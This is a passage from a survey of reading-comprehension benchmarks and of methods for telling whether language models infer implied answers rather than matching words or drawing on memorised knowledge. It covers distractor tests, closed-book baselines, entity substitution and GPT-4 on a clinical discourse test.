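*Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (Xu, Ritchie and colleagues, 2022) introduces FairytaleQA, a set of 10,580 questions about 278 fairy tales. Five people with training in education, psychology or cognitive science wrote the questions, labelling 7,880 of them explicit (74.5 per cent) and 2,700 implicit (25.5 per cent). They answered each explicit question with the shortest sufficient phrase from the story. The reader cannot find the answer to an implicit question directly in the text and must reach it by "either reformulating language or making inference".

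Under that definition, some questions labeled implicit can be answered by lookup, and some labeled explicit require inference. In one story, a prince breaks open a crow's egg, "and what should he find but the most beautiful little palace". The question about what happened when he broke the egg is labeled implicit, although the answer, that he found a beautiful palace inside, closely paraphrases the text. In another story, a foreign doctor comes to court to treat a princess who has grown horns, and the question asks who the doctor will turn out to be. It is labeled explicit, presumably because the answer, "the lad", appears in the text. But the question asks for a prediction, and the reader has to infer that the doctor is the lad.

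Xu and colleagues trained BART, a language model from 2019, on most of the dataset and tested it on the rest. They graded its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two answers share in the same order.

| Test questions | BART trained on FairytaleQA | Human | BART as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.620 | 0.750 | 83% |
| Implicit | 0.286 | 0.330 | 87% |

The paper concludes that implicit questions are much harder for both people and models, but much of the gap could come from the grading. The human scores compare one annotator's answer with another's. The reference answers for how the princess felt about her horns are "upset", "angry" and "horrified", which are all sensible but share no words. Explicit answers come from the text, so two people will usually choose similar words. Relative to the human scores, BART did slightly better on implicit questions than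 on explicit ones.

Part of RACE now has labels too. In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) labelled 1,181 of the 3,498 questions in its high-school test set, after removing those with serious errors and those the scheme couldn't handle. They recorded how each question's wording and its correct answer each relate to the text, choosing between a literal match, a synonymous match and several levels of inference. They also marked any words in the text that make each option plausible.

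Fewer than 100 of the 1,181 questions rely only on literal or synonymous matches, so more than 91 per cent need inference by this count. Lai and colleagues put the figure for high-school questions at 61 per cent. Part of the difference must come from the rule, because Zyrianova and colleagues count working out what a pronoun refers to as inference. By their rule, "Mara took a room at the inn" would be an inference from "She took a room at the inn". Questions that need only this kind of inference would have to be moved to the stated group before using the labels to compare stated with implied answers, because the stated group would otherwise be too small.

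### QuAIL and the line between a good guess and no answer

QuAIL comes closest to separating what a passage states, what it suggests and what it does not give. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, collected 800 texts of 300 to 350 words from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories. Each comes with 18 multiple-choice questions, two for each of nine types:

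- *Text-based*: facts, the order of events, and who a character is.
- *World knowledge*: causes, characters' qualities, their beliefs, what happens next, and how long events last. The text alone does not settle the answer, but general knowledge makes one option more likely.
- *Unanswerable*: neither the text nor general knowledge favours any option.

Each question has four options, one of which is always "Not enough information". In one story, a hunter shoots his companion Ranur through the heart after a beast has bitten him. The question about the colour of the beast's fur is text-based. Inferring that Ranur probably died instantly requires world knowledge, and the question about what happened to his body is unanswerable.

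The groups only roughly match "stated", "suggested" and "not given". Working out the order of two events may require inference, and Rogers and colleagues note that questions about causes can belong in either the text-based or the world-knowledge group. Still, five of the nine question types ask for a likely answer that goes beyond the text, and the same test requires a model to recognise when no answer is likely.

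People found that combination difficult. Two volunteers answered a sample of 180 questions, and the team compared their choices with the official answers using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure with the same scale as kappa. With all question types mixed, agreement on the unanswerable questions was only 0.25. When the team left out the world-knowledge questions, that figure rose to 0.83. Agreement on the world-knowledge questions also improved when volunteers answered them separately, for example from 0.62 to 0.85 for questions about characters' beliefs.

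The sample was small, with perhaps 20 unanswerable questions, but the change was large. A likely explanation is that readers know when a text doesn't give an answer, and can pick the most likely option when asked, but don't agree on when a guess is good enough. Anyone testing a model on QuAIL should therefore tell it how much guessing is acceptable. A model that chooses "buried in the ground" for Ranur's body goes beyond the passage, but a careful person who has just answered several questions that reward guessing might do the same.

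The answer key also needs checking. The team examined 180 questions that students had edited and 180 that had been checked automatically. The set of answers was faulty in 11.1 per cent of the edited questions, usually because more than one option was correct, and in 16.7 per cent of the automatically checked ones.

### BoolQ and MRCEval

Christopher Clark and colleagues released BoolQ in 2019. It pairs yes/no questions that people had typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia. The people asking wanted to know the answer and hadn't seen the passage, so their wording often differs from it, and the passage may settle the question only indirectly. In a hand count, Clark and colleagues found that the passage directly asserted or denied the point for only about two in five questions. People scored 90 per cent and the best model of the time scored 80.4 per cent.

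BoolQ's yes-or-no answers convey very little. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 62 per cent of the time, and a model can't answer "probably". BoolQ also doesn't label which questions require inference, so a total score doesn't separate the direct cases from the indirect ones.

*MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is newer and broader. It contains 2,103 multiple-choice questions, mostly adapted from existing datasets, that cover 13 skills. GPT-4o wrote many of the wrong options. To make the benchmark hard, the team gave every candidate question to three small models and kept only the questions that at least one model got wrong. They then tested 28 models on the benchmark.

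Alibaba's Qwen-max had the highest average, 59.4 per cent, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 59.3. Scores varied widely between skills. GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on simple facts about people and things, which came from SQuAD, and 81.5 per cent on questions that need several steps of reasoning, but 58.5 per cent on commonsense questions, whose answers a passage often only suggests.

GPT-4o scored well on lookup, fairly well on entailed answers and poorly on suggested ones. These gaps could have causes other than skill, because the questions for each skill come from a different source, with its own passages, question style and error rate. Filtering for difficulty also tends to keep faulty questions, because when a question's answer key is wrong, the small models will usually appear to get it wrong. Ma and colleagues used automated checks but did not clean the data by hand. Some of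 the published numbers also conflict. Several models have a score of 57.1 per cent on questions about events, which is impossible with the 18 questions listed for that skill.

### What a high total score hides

The table brings the eight benchmarks together. Where scores are out of 100, F1 appears after the number, and a percentage means accuracy.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Label on each question? | Share needing inference | Human score | Model score (year) |
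|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Copied span | No | 20.5% | 80.7 to 91.2 F1, depending on method | 85.8 F1 (2018), since overtaken |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Copied span or no answer | Only answerable or not | Not counted | 89.5 F1 | 66.3 F1 (2018), since overtaken |
| NewsQA | Copied span | No | 33.9% | 69.4 F1 | 50.0 F1 (2016) |
| RACE | Four options | For 1,181 questions | 59.2% | 73.3% for paid workers; estimated ceiling 94.5% | 86.8% (2022) |
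| FairytaleQA | Free text | Explicit or implicit | 25.5% "implicit" | ROUGE-L 0.750 explicit, 0.330 implicit | 0.620 explicit, 0.286 implicit (2022) |
| QuAIL | Four options, one of them "not enough information" | Nine types | Five of nine types | Agreement with the key: 0.60 | Up to 30% below the same system's score on the most similar dataset (2020) |
| BoolQ | Yes or no | No | About 60% | 90% | 80.4% (2019), since overtaken |
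| MRCEval | Multiple choice | 13 skills | 37% labelled "reasoning" | None in the main results | 59.4% (2025) |

SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ are saturated. Models had passed the human scores on all three by about 2020, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. RACE is close to saturation. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) report 86.8 per cent for a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa model, far above the paid workers' score. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap to the 94.5 per cent ceiling is real, because the ceiling is Lai and colleagues' estimate of how many questions are valid. In a later study that Zyrianova and colleagues cite, readers unanimously judged that 18 per cent of the questions had no unique correct answer.

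MRCEval was far from saturated in early 2025, but models have improved a lot since, so its best published score is a poor guide to how hard current models would find it.

Whether a model does "better than people" also depends on how human performance was measured. The original SQuAD paper put it at 86.8 F1, and the 2018 paper gives 91.2 for a corrected version. Trischler and colleagues had four people answer 1,000 questions and got 80.7. A model scoring 85 would beat only the last of these figures.

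Even on a fair comparison, a total score is an average weighted by question type:

total score = the sum, over all types, of (share of questions × accuracy on that type)

Suppose a model gets every word-matching and paraphrase question right, half of the inference questions, and none of the ambiguous ones. Based on the hand-counted shares, it would score about 84 per cent on SQuAD and 65 per cent on RACE. Its ability to infer is the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the SQuAD score would probably overestimate it. Sen and Saffari drew a similar contrast in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, which studied models based on BERT, an early Google language model. They wrote that models had reached "superhuman" scores on datasets such as SQuAD without outperforming people at answering questions more generally.

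To test inference, it is better to choose questions by the reasoning they require than to look for difficult passages. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues collected 4,340 questions about passages from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate admission tests. The source, length and readability of a passage had no significant effect on how far models fell behind people. The largest gap was on the children's stories, at 19.0 points, and the smallest was on articles from the magazine *Slate*, at 6.8. The type of reasoning did matter, with numerical and logical questions relatively difficult.

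### Which benchmark to use for each ability

QuAIL is the best starting point for testing whether a model can *answer* questions whose answers are stated and questions whose answers are implied. Every text has questions of all nine types, so a researcher can compare the types on the same passages. Once the researcher has checked the answer key and removed questions with more than one correct option, the factual questions can represent stated answers and the world-knowledge questions can represent suggested ones. QuAIL has no separate group for entailed answers. The labelled part of RACE can supply some, but they need relabelling with the cancellation test. On either benchmark, scores for each question type are more informative than the total. The leaderboard on the project's website, *QuAIL*, splits scores by type but was last updated in June 2021.

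None of the eight benchmarks asks a model to label its answers as stated or inferred. Researchers can build that test by giving a model a passage and a correct answer, then asking how the passage supports the answer. FairytaleQA has plenty of suitable material, but scoring against its "explicit" and "implicit" labels would penalise a model for correctly saying that the passage states what the prince found in the egg. A few hundred questions relabelled with the four categories would be more useful than all 10,580 with the original labels. The ReCo and INLI datasets already pair passages with labelled statements, so they need less adaptation, although they too group entailed claims with suggested ones.

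Testing *marking* requires free-text answers. Of the eight benchmarks, only FairytaleQA uses them. ROUGE-L is unsuitable for grading this ability because it would lower the score of an answer that added a correct "the story doesn't say, but". People, or a grader they have checked, need to judge whether each answer shows what the model inferred.

QuAIL questions also work with the options removed, but the wording of some reveals what kind of answer is expected. "Ranur probably died:" shows that the answer is a guess, so a researcher should delete "probably" and see whether the model supplies it. The test should include factual questions, to catch models that hedge every answer, and some unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, to catch models that answer anyway. One of these asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the passage mentions but doesn't name.

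## Ruling out answers reached without the inference

A model can answer an implied question correctly without inferring the answer from the passage. It might rely on surface matching, the matching of words and answer types that often finds copied answers. It might also have learned the answer from its training data. For example, a model trained on some British postal history could answer the RACE question about the first postage stamp without using the passage.

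Researchers test for surface matching by changing the text so that matching words leads to a wrong answer. They test for reliance on knowledge from training by removing the passage or rewriting it to contradict what the model has learned.

### Word matching in older models

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested 16 models on SQuAD after adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program altered the question, such as by swapping names and numbers for similar ones, made up an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. For the question of which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the original paragraph gives John Elway. The added sentence says that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore number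 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and one of the stronger models switched its answer from Elway to Dean.

Over 1,000 questions, the models' average fell from 75.4 to 36.4 F1. Part of that drop comes from the method, which tried up to five added sentences per question and kept whichever produced the worst answer. People lost 13.1 points under the same rule, since anyone tested several times will sometimes slip. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points (from 92.6 to 89.2), while the models' published scores average 46.6, a loss of nearly 29. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6 per cent of the new errors came from the added sentence.

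Training on distractor sentences helped less than it first seemed to. One retrained model scored 70.4 on the original test, up from 34.8, but only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. Distractors therefore need to vary in form and position.

The same control works for implied questions. Suppose the question is "Did Mara reach the quay before the last ferry to Anselm was due to leave?" A researcher could add this sentence to the ferry passage: "Lara reached the quay before the last ferry to Brennan was due to leave." It contradicts nothing in the passage, but it shares nearly every word with the question and suggests the wrong answer.

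Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained and tested models on five datasets after scrambling either the questions or the passages to remove the information they carried. On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks built from artificial stories, models without a usable question still got more than half the answers right on 14 tasks. In another dataset, models read 20 sentences from a children's book and fill in a word missing from the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one model did better without the 20 sentences (55.7 per cent correct) than with them (52.5 per cent).

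SQuAD did well on this test. A model that scored 79.1 F1 on the intact data scored 4.0 without the passage and 14.8 without the question. Yet Jia and Liang had shown that SQuAD models relied heavily on shared words. Both results can hold because a model can't match words between the question and the passage if either is missing. A low question-only score therefore shows that the model uses the passage, but possibly only to match words.

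### Questions that needed less inference than intended

Even questions written to require several steps can sometimes be answered in fewer. Each question in HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, is meant to require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which are mixed with eight irrelevant ones. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine information across them. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best models at the time scored just under 70.

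One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing anything about the reserve.

People can take the same shortcut. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 with one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs withheld. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 required both. The single-paragraph model did worse on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, mostly scoring little better than chance.

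Withholding part of the evidence is a useful check on any entailed answer. If the passage omits the ferry's departure time and a model still concludes that Mara arrived after the ferry was due to leave, it cannot have compared the two times. It may be relying on the room at the inn, or on how such stories usually turn out.

In *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension*, Wadhwa, Embar and colleagues (2018) tried to write questions that models could not answer by matching. Their pilot dataset, ParallelQA, has 51 questions about pairs of passages, one from the news and one from Wikipedia. In one pair, the Wikipedia passage reports that Malawi's President Banda lost an election, and a news story from before the vote describes Bakili Muluzi as the favourite. A model has to combine the two passages to answer which party won. Three models that scored between 77 and 80 F1 on SQuAD scored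 between 43 and 50 on ParallelQA. The models' most common mistake was to answer from a sentence that shared many words with the question.

The models' failure to make inferences may not explain the whole drop in performance. The models were trained on SQuAD but tested on longer texts in a different style, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that some questions needed only one of the two passages. The passages also only suggest the expected answer about Malawi, because both could be true even if a third candidate had beaten Banda and Muluzi.

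Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) proposed a stricter standard in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*. A model should answer correctly, rely mainly on information a competent reader would find relevant, and keep doing so when the material changes in ways that wouldn't trouble such a reader. To test this, they edited questions or passages so that the correct answer changed.

One passage quotes the composer Górecki mentioning an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. In the edited passage, the person with the aunt is a nephew called Mike Wazowski, whom the passage then calls "he". The answer is now Wazowski, but a reader has good reason to give it only after working out who "he" is. On 100 questions of this kind, the best model, RoBERTa-large (a 2019 relative of BERT), fell from 92.0 to 70.7 F1, and a large version of BERT fell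 from 86.2 to 50.8.

The models did much better on comparisons. Changing "Which film came out earlier?" to "later" barely lowered RoBERTa-large's score, from 99.4 to 98.9. But it scored only 77.2 when the new comparison word hadn't appeared in its training questions, so it had probably learned particular words instead of comparison in general. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to measure directly which words influenced each answer. Their two measures showed opposite trends as models grew larger, so editing the text and checking the answer is more dependable.

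### Subtler short cuts in large language models

Large language models no longer seem to rely on simple word matching. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) gave three of them HotpotQA questions with added paragraphs worded like the question, a method that had badly misled earlier models. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 F1 without the extra paragraphs and 51.7 with them, and the other two models were equally unaffected.

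Bhuiya and colleagues then wrote paragraphs that led step by step to a wrong answer. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played home games. The invented paragraphs say that the team played its *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500. With four such paragraphs added, GPT-3.5 fell from 78.5 to 43.1 F1, and GPT-4 lost 14 points. This distractor is a little unfair, since a playoff game can also be a home game, but people who tried a sample of the altered questions had no difficulty with them. The models date from 2023, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how current models would do. The method should remain useful, because writers can make the distractors as subtle as they like.

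Researchers can also remove the words that the question shares with the passage. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 benchmark, hides a key sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks about it in different words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the model reads that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and must name the character who has been to Dresden. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts this test so that the model must also cite the sentence that supports its answer. A wrong citation is a good reason to doubt that the model used the evidence, but a correct one is weaker evidence that it did, because a model could choose an answer first and then look for support.

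Bhuiya and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B scored 68.7 F1 on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence, and still scored 44.2 on a similar set with a necessary paragraph missing. They attribute the second score to shortcuts in the text, but HotpotQA asks about facts from Wikipedia, which the model may already have known. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to remove the other paragraphs too.

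### The closed-book baseline

The closed-book baseline is the model's accuracy on the same questions without the passage. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that automated systems could do significantly better than chance without it. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on three datasets whose questions combine facts from several documents, but withheld the documents. GPT-4o gave exactly the expected answer to 41 per cent of the questions from HotpotQA, 35 per cent from 2WikiMQA and 27 per cent from MuSiQue.

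Fang and colleagues take such scores as a sign that models memorised the benchmarks, but a model may instead know the underlying facts from elsewhere or guess well, especially when a question names the only two possible answers. The cause hardly matters for a test of inference, because in every case the model could answer without the passage.

Some benchmark designers remove these questions in advance. *RECON* (2026), which tests reasoning over long case files, put 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the files, and flagged any question that at least two of them answered correctly. These three models score low without the files on the remaining questions because the filter kept only questions that at most one of them answered correctly. Another model may know different things, so researchers need to measure its score without the files separately.

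The wording of the prompt also matters. *RECON* told the models to abstain unless they were confident, which is sensible for a filter. But a baseline for correcting scores should require an answer, because a model that can't work out the answer from the passage will often guess.

### Correcting accuracy for what the model already knew

Suppose a model that has the passage answers 95 per cent of stated questions and 80 per cent of implied questions correctly. Without the passage, it answers 20 per cent of the stated questions and 50 per cent of the implied ones correctly. Implied questions could well have the higher baseline because their answers can be easier to guess. The departure time of the ferry to Anselm is hard to guess, but a model asked whether Mara missed the last ferry may say yes without reading the passage.

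The correction asks how many of the questions that the model couldn't otherwise answer it could answer with the passage:

share gained from the passage = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The corrected score is (0.95 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 94 per cent, for stated questions and (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 60 per cent, for implied questions. The correction widens the gap between them from 15 points to 34.

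The table adds three results calculated from Fang and colleagues' published scores:

| Questions | With passage | Without passage | Share gained from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated (example) | 95% | 20% | 94% |
| Implied (example) | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o on 2WikiMQA | 72% | 35% | 57% |
| GPT-4o on HotpotQA | 69% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA | 64% | 28% | 50% |

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o scores five points higher than Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B when both are given the passage, but the passage raises GPT-4o's score slightly less than it raises Qwen3-8B's. GPT-4o's lead seems to come from what it learned in training.

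The formula assumes that the passage never makes the model miss a question it would have answered correctly without it. In the example, the model answers 50 of every 100 implied questions correctly without the passage and 80 with it, so the formula credits the passage with only 30 correct answers. If the passage made the model miss 10 of the first 50, the model would have answered 40 of those and 40 of the remaining 50 correctly, and the true share would be 80 per cent instead of 60.

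Adding a passage sometimes makes a model abandon an answer it has learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which six models did this in more than 60 per cent of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. Such losses should be much rarer in a reading test, where the passages normally support the right answer.

Researchers can avoid the assumption by recording the result for each question. They can then give the model the passage and measure its accuracy on only the questions it got wrong without it, preferably over several attempts to weed out lucky guesses. This accuracy still includes any gains from matching words, so the controls for surface matching are still needed. It also leaves out questions the model could answer without the passage, even though it may have drawn the inference properly on some of them when given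 the passage.

### Invented names and swapped facts

Another way to stop models from answering with knowledge from training is to invent the people and places in the passage. Mara and the Anselm ferry don't exist, so no model can have learned the timetable. But a model can still have learned what usually happens to people who arrive late, so invented passages need a closed-book baseline too, particularly for suggested answers.

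A more demanding test is to give the model a passage that contradicts what it has learned. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this by replacing the answer throughout the passage with another name, date or number, a method called entity substitution. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. A model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

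Longpre and colleagues considered only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap, and calculated a *memorisation ratio*:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

The tests used versions of T5, a Google language model, trained to answer questions. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent for the smallest version to at least 50 per cent for the largest. In one comparison, adding passages with swapped answers to the training data reduced the ratio from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent.

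The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, and these were common. Some arose because the swaps could produce nonsense, such as a passage saying that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". People marked the expected answer 82 per cent of the time in substituted passages, compared with 91 per cent in the originals.

Recent models follow a contradicting passage far more readily. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each preceded by one sentence with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, these rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent. Models also followed the sentence less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed it for 84.6 per cent of the most obscure facts and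 53.8 per cent of the best known.

Those sentences gave the wrong answer outright, so the experiment tested only lookup. Questions with implied answers may be harder. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, identified what each model believed, then wrote passages that agreed with that belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy the sentence containing the answer. They made every model do worse when it had to paraphrase or infer an answer from the passage, even though it had been instructed to ignore its beliefs. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with the absurd passages than with those that matched its beliefs.

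The copying task and the inference task used different formats and scoring methods, which may account for some of the contrast. Still, a model could pass an entity-substitution test on questions whose answers the passage states, yet answer from memory when it has to infer. Researchers should run the test separately on each kind of question.

Researchers should also check how they grade the replies. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true, false and invented facts. When the model Kimi K3 graded the texts, those based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded them, the difference was three to four times as large.

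Many inferences combine the passage with outside knowledge, so a model shouldn't ignore everything it learned in training either. If a passage says that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, a reader asked which country it is in also needs to know that Rome is in Italy. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models fail at such questions either by ignoring the false premise or by following it too closely.

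For implied questions, the most useful edit changes a fact that the inference depends on. If Mara reaches the quay at 8.50 instead of 9.10, the answer to "Did she arrive after the last ferry was due to leave?" changes from yes to no. The edit doesn't change how many words the question shares with the passage, or any general fact about ferries, so a model that matches words or assumes that stories are about late arrivals will tend to give the same answer to both versions. Researchers should therefore give credit only when the model gets both right, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Suggested answers need more care. Even if Mara arrives at 8.50, her room at the inn hints that she didn't sail, so readers have to relabel the edited passage before researchers use it to score a model.

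## Comparing accuracy on stated and implied questions

The simplest way to compare a model's handling of the two kinds of question is to subtract one score from the other:

gap = accuracy on stated questions − accuracy on implied questions

A positive gap means that the model did worse when the passage only implied the answer. The gap depends on how researchers score replies that are neither right nor wrong, and on any other differences between the two sets of questions.

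### GPT-4 and a medical reading test

In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) gave GPT-4 the Discourse Comprehension Test, which speech and language specialists use with people who have brain injuries. Each story in the test is about 200 words long, describes a mildly funny event and comes with eight yes/no questions. Four questions have stated answers and four have implied ones, and in each group two are about the main idea and two are about details. The test's users keep the stories out of public view, so GPT-4 was probably not trained on them.

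In March 2024, Shultz and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eleven stories, with 44 stated and 44 implied questions in total. It answered all the stated questions and 38 of the implied ones correctly. On the other six, it gave noncommittal replies such as "not specified", which the researchers scored as half a point each. They compared the results with those of 40 adults without brain damage, who had each listened to five of the stories for an earlier study.

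| | Stated | Implied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.3% (770 of 800) | 90.5% (724 of 800) | 5.8 points |
| GPT-4, half a point for declining | 100% (44 of 44) | 93.2% (41 of 44) | 6.8 points |
| GPT-4, no points for declining | 100% (44 of 44) | 86.4% (38 of 44) | 13.6 points |

GPT-4's gap is either about the same as people's or more than twice as large, depending on the value of six replies.

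Shultz and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 differed from people, and found no significant difference on either kind of question. The published counts also allow a test of whether GPT-4 did worse on implied questions than on stated ones. Fisher's exact test asks how often all six declined replies would fall on implied questions if they were scattered at random over the 88:

(44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40 × 39) ÷ (88 × 87 × 86 × 85 × 84 × 83) ≈ 0.013

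All six misses could equally have fallen on the stated questions, so the two-sided probability (p) is twice that, about 0.026, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With half points, the result is roughly equivalent to three misses, and p is about 0.24.

Even the strict result is weaker than it looks, because Fisher's test treats the 88 questions as independent, and questions about the same story are not. A story with few clues could easily produce two declined replies. A more cautious test counts each story once, by whether GPT-4 did better on its stated or its implied questions. This gives a p-value of 0.03 if the six replies came from six different stories, and 0.06 if two of them came from the same story.

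The gap comes almost entirely from questions about details. GPT-4 correctly answered 21 of 22 implied questions about main ideas, but only 17 of 22 about details. People also did worst on implied questions about details.

### Failed inferences or careful reading

The six "not specified" replies could be failures of inference. The prompt asked for yes or no, the test has an accepted answer to every question, and people gave that answer to about nine in ten of the implied questions. By that standard, the model was too cautious when it replied "not specified", because the story implied an answer.

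They could also be signs that GPT-4 correctly detected that no sentence in the story gave the answer. For example, in one of the test's published stories, some women hold a garage sale, make a pitcher of iced tea and sit down in the shade. Asked whether it was cold that day, GPT-4 answered "No", which is the accepted answer, but added that the story gave no information about the temperature. Shultz and colleagues counted this as correct. If GPT-4 had written only the comment about missing information, it would have earned half a point or nothing.

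The comment is accurate if it means that the story doesn't state the temperature, but wrong if it means that the story gives no clues. The "No" doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the iced tea and the shade, since a model might answer "no" to anything the story doesn't mention. The story also only suggests the accepted answer, since it could go on to say that the day was cold and that the women drank iced tea all year round.

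All six declined replies were to implied questions, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a model that couldn't infer would also get stuck only where the answer was missing from the text. A second experiment by Shultz and colleagues is more helpful. When they asked GPT-4 for plain summaries of the stories, it included few inferences. When they asked it to mention main ideas that a reader must infer, it produced 54 across the eleven stories. This somewhat favours the second explanation, since GPT-4 could evidently go beyond the text when asked. But the researchers counted these inferences without using them to answer the six questions, and some in the published example are vague, such as the women's "community spirit". Five of the six questions also concerned details, which the new prompt didn't ask for.

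Two additions to the test would give a clearer answer. After each declined reply, a researcher could ask the model which answer is more likely, to find out whether it could make the inference. The test could also include questions whose answers the story neither states nor implies. A model that declines these far more often than implied questions is distinguishing the two, while one that declines both equally often is responding only to the lack of an explicit answer. It is better to report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately than to combine them into one score with half points.

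### The same fact written two ways

The stated and implied questions in the Discourse Comprehension Test are about different things, so one set may be harder for reasons unrelated to inference. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (Stramiglio, Schimmenti and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by expressing the same fact in two ways. The researchers picked one fact about each of 10,000 people in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4o then wrote two short biographies of each person, one stating the fact and the other implying it. For example, one biography calls Vincent Rodriguez III a "famous television actor", while the other mentions "his talent in various television productions".

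A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, was asked a question about the fact in each version. It gave no answer for 14.6 per cent of the implicit biographies and 1.3 per cent of the explicit ones. Its answers from the implicit versions were significantly further in meaning from the database entry, though some were merely less precise, such as "actor" for "television actor".

This is better evidence of a gap than the eleven stories, because the sample is large and the same facts appear in both stated and implied form. But the missing answers are as ambiguous as GPT-4's six replies. A person with talent in television productions, for example, could be a singer or a presenter. The paper's examples of implicit information range from certain to likely. Sarah must have been born on 15 June 1990 if she celebrated her twentieth birthday on 15 June 2010. Zuhdi, who attends church every Sunday, is probably a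 Christian, but he could be there for another reason, such as playing the organ. Where GPT-4o hid a fact so well that it could not be inferred, leaving the answer blank was correct.

Stramiglio and colleagues then tested whether training could close the gap. They trained three small models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to choose a person's occupation from five options, such as film actor and film director. Without this training, the models were right only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

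| Biographies used in training | Biographies used in the test | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek R1 Distill | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Explicit | 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Explicit | Implicit | 71.6% | 67.1% | 58.1% |
| Implicit | Implicit | 91.1% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Both | Explicit | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Both | Implicit | 93.3% | 90.7% | 92.5% |

Models trained only on explicit biographies scored 17 to 31 points lower on implicit ones. When the training included implicit biographies, the gap disappeared or slightly reversed. Stramiglio and colleagues conclude that models do poorly on implicit text mainly because their training includes too little of it, not because of a limit in their design.

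That may be right, but the models could also have learned something narrower. GPT-4o wrote all the biographies, and they covered only five occupations, so a model could do well by learning the hints GPT-4o used most often for each. The retrained model that learned to ignore the last sentence of a SQuAD paragraph had found a shortcut of this kind. Testing the trained models on biographies written by people would show how much of the improvement carries over.

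### When the model has to find the evidence first

The stories and biographies were short enough that the evidence was easy to find. In a long document or a large collection, a model can fail to find the evidence it needs to make an inference. Evidence that only implies an answer can be harder to find because it tends to share fewer words with the question.

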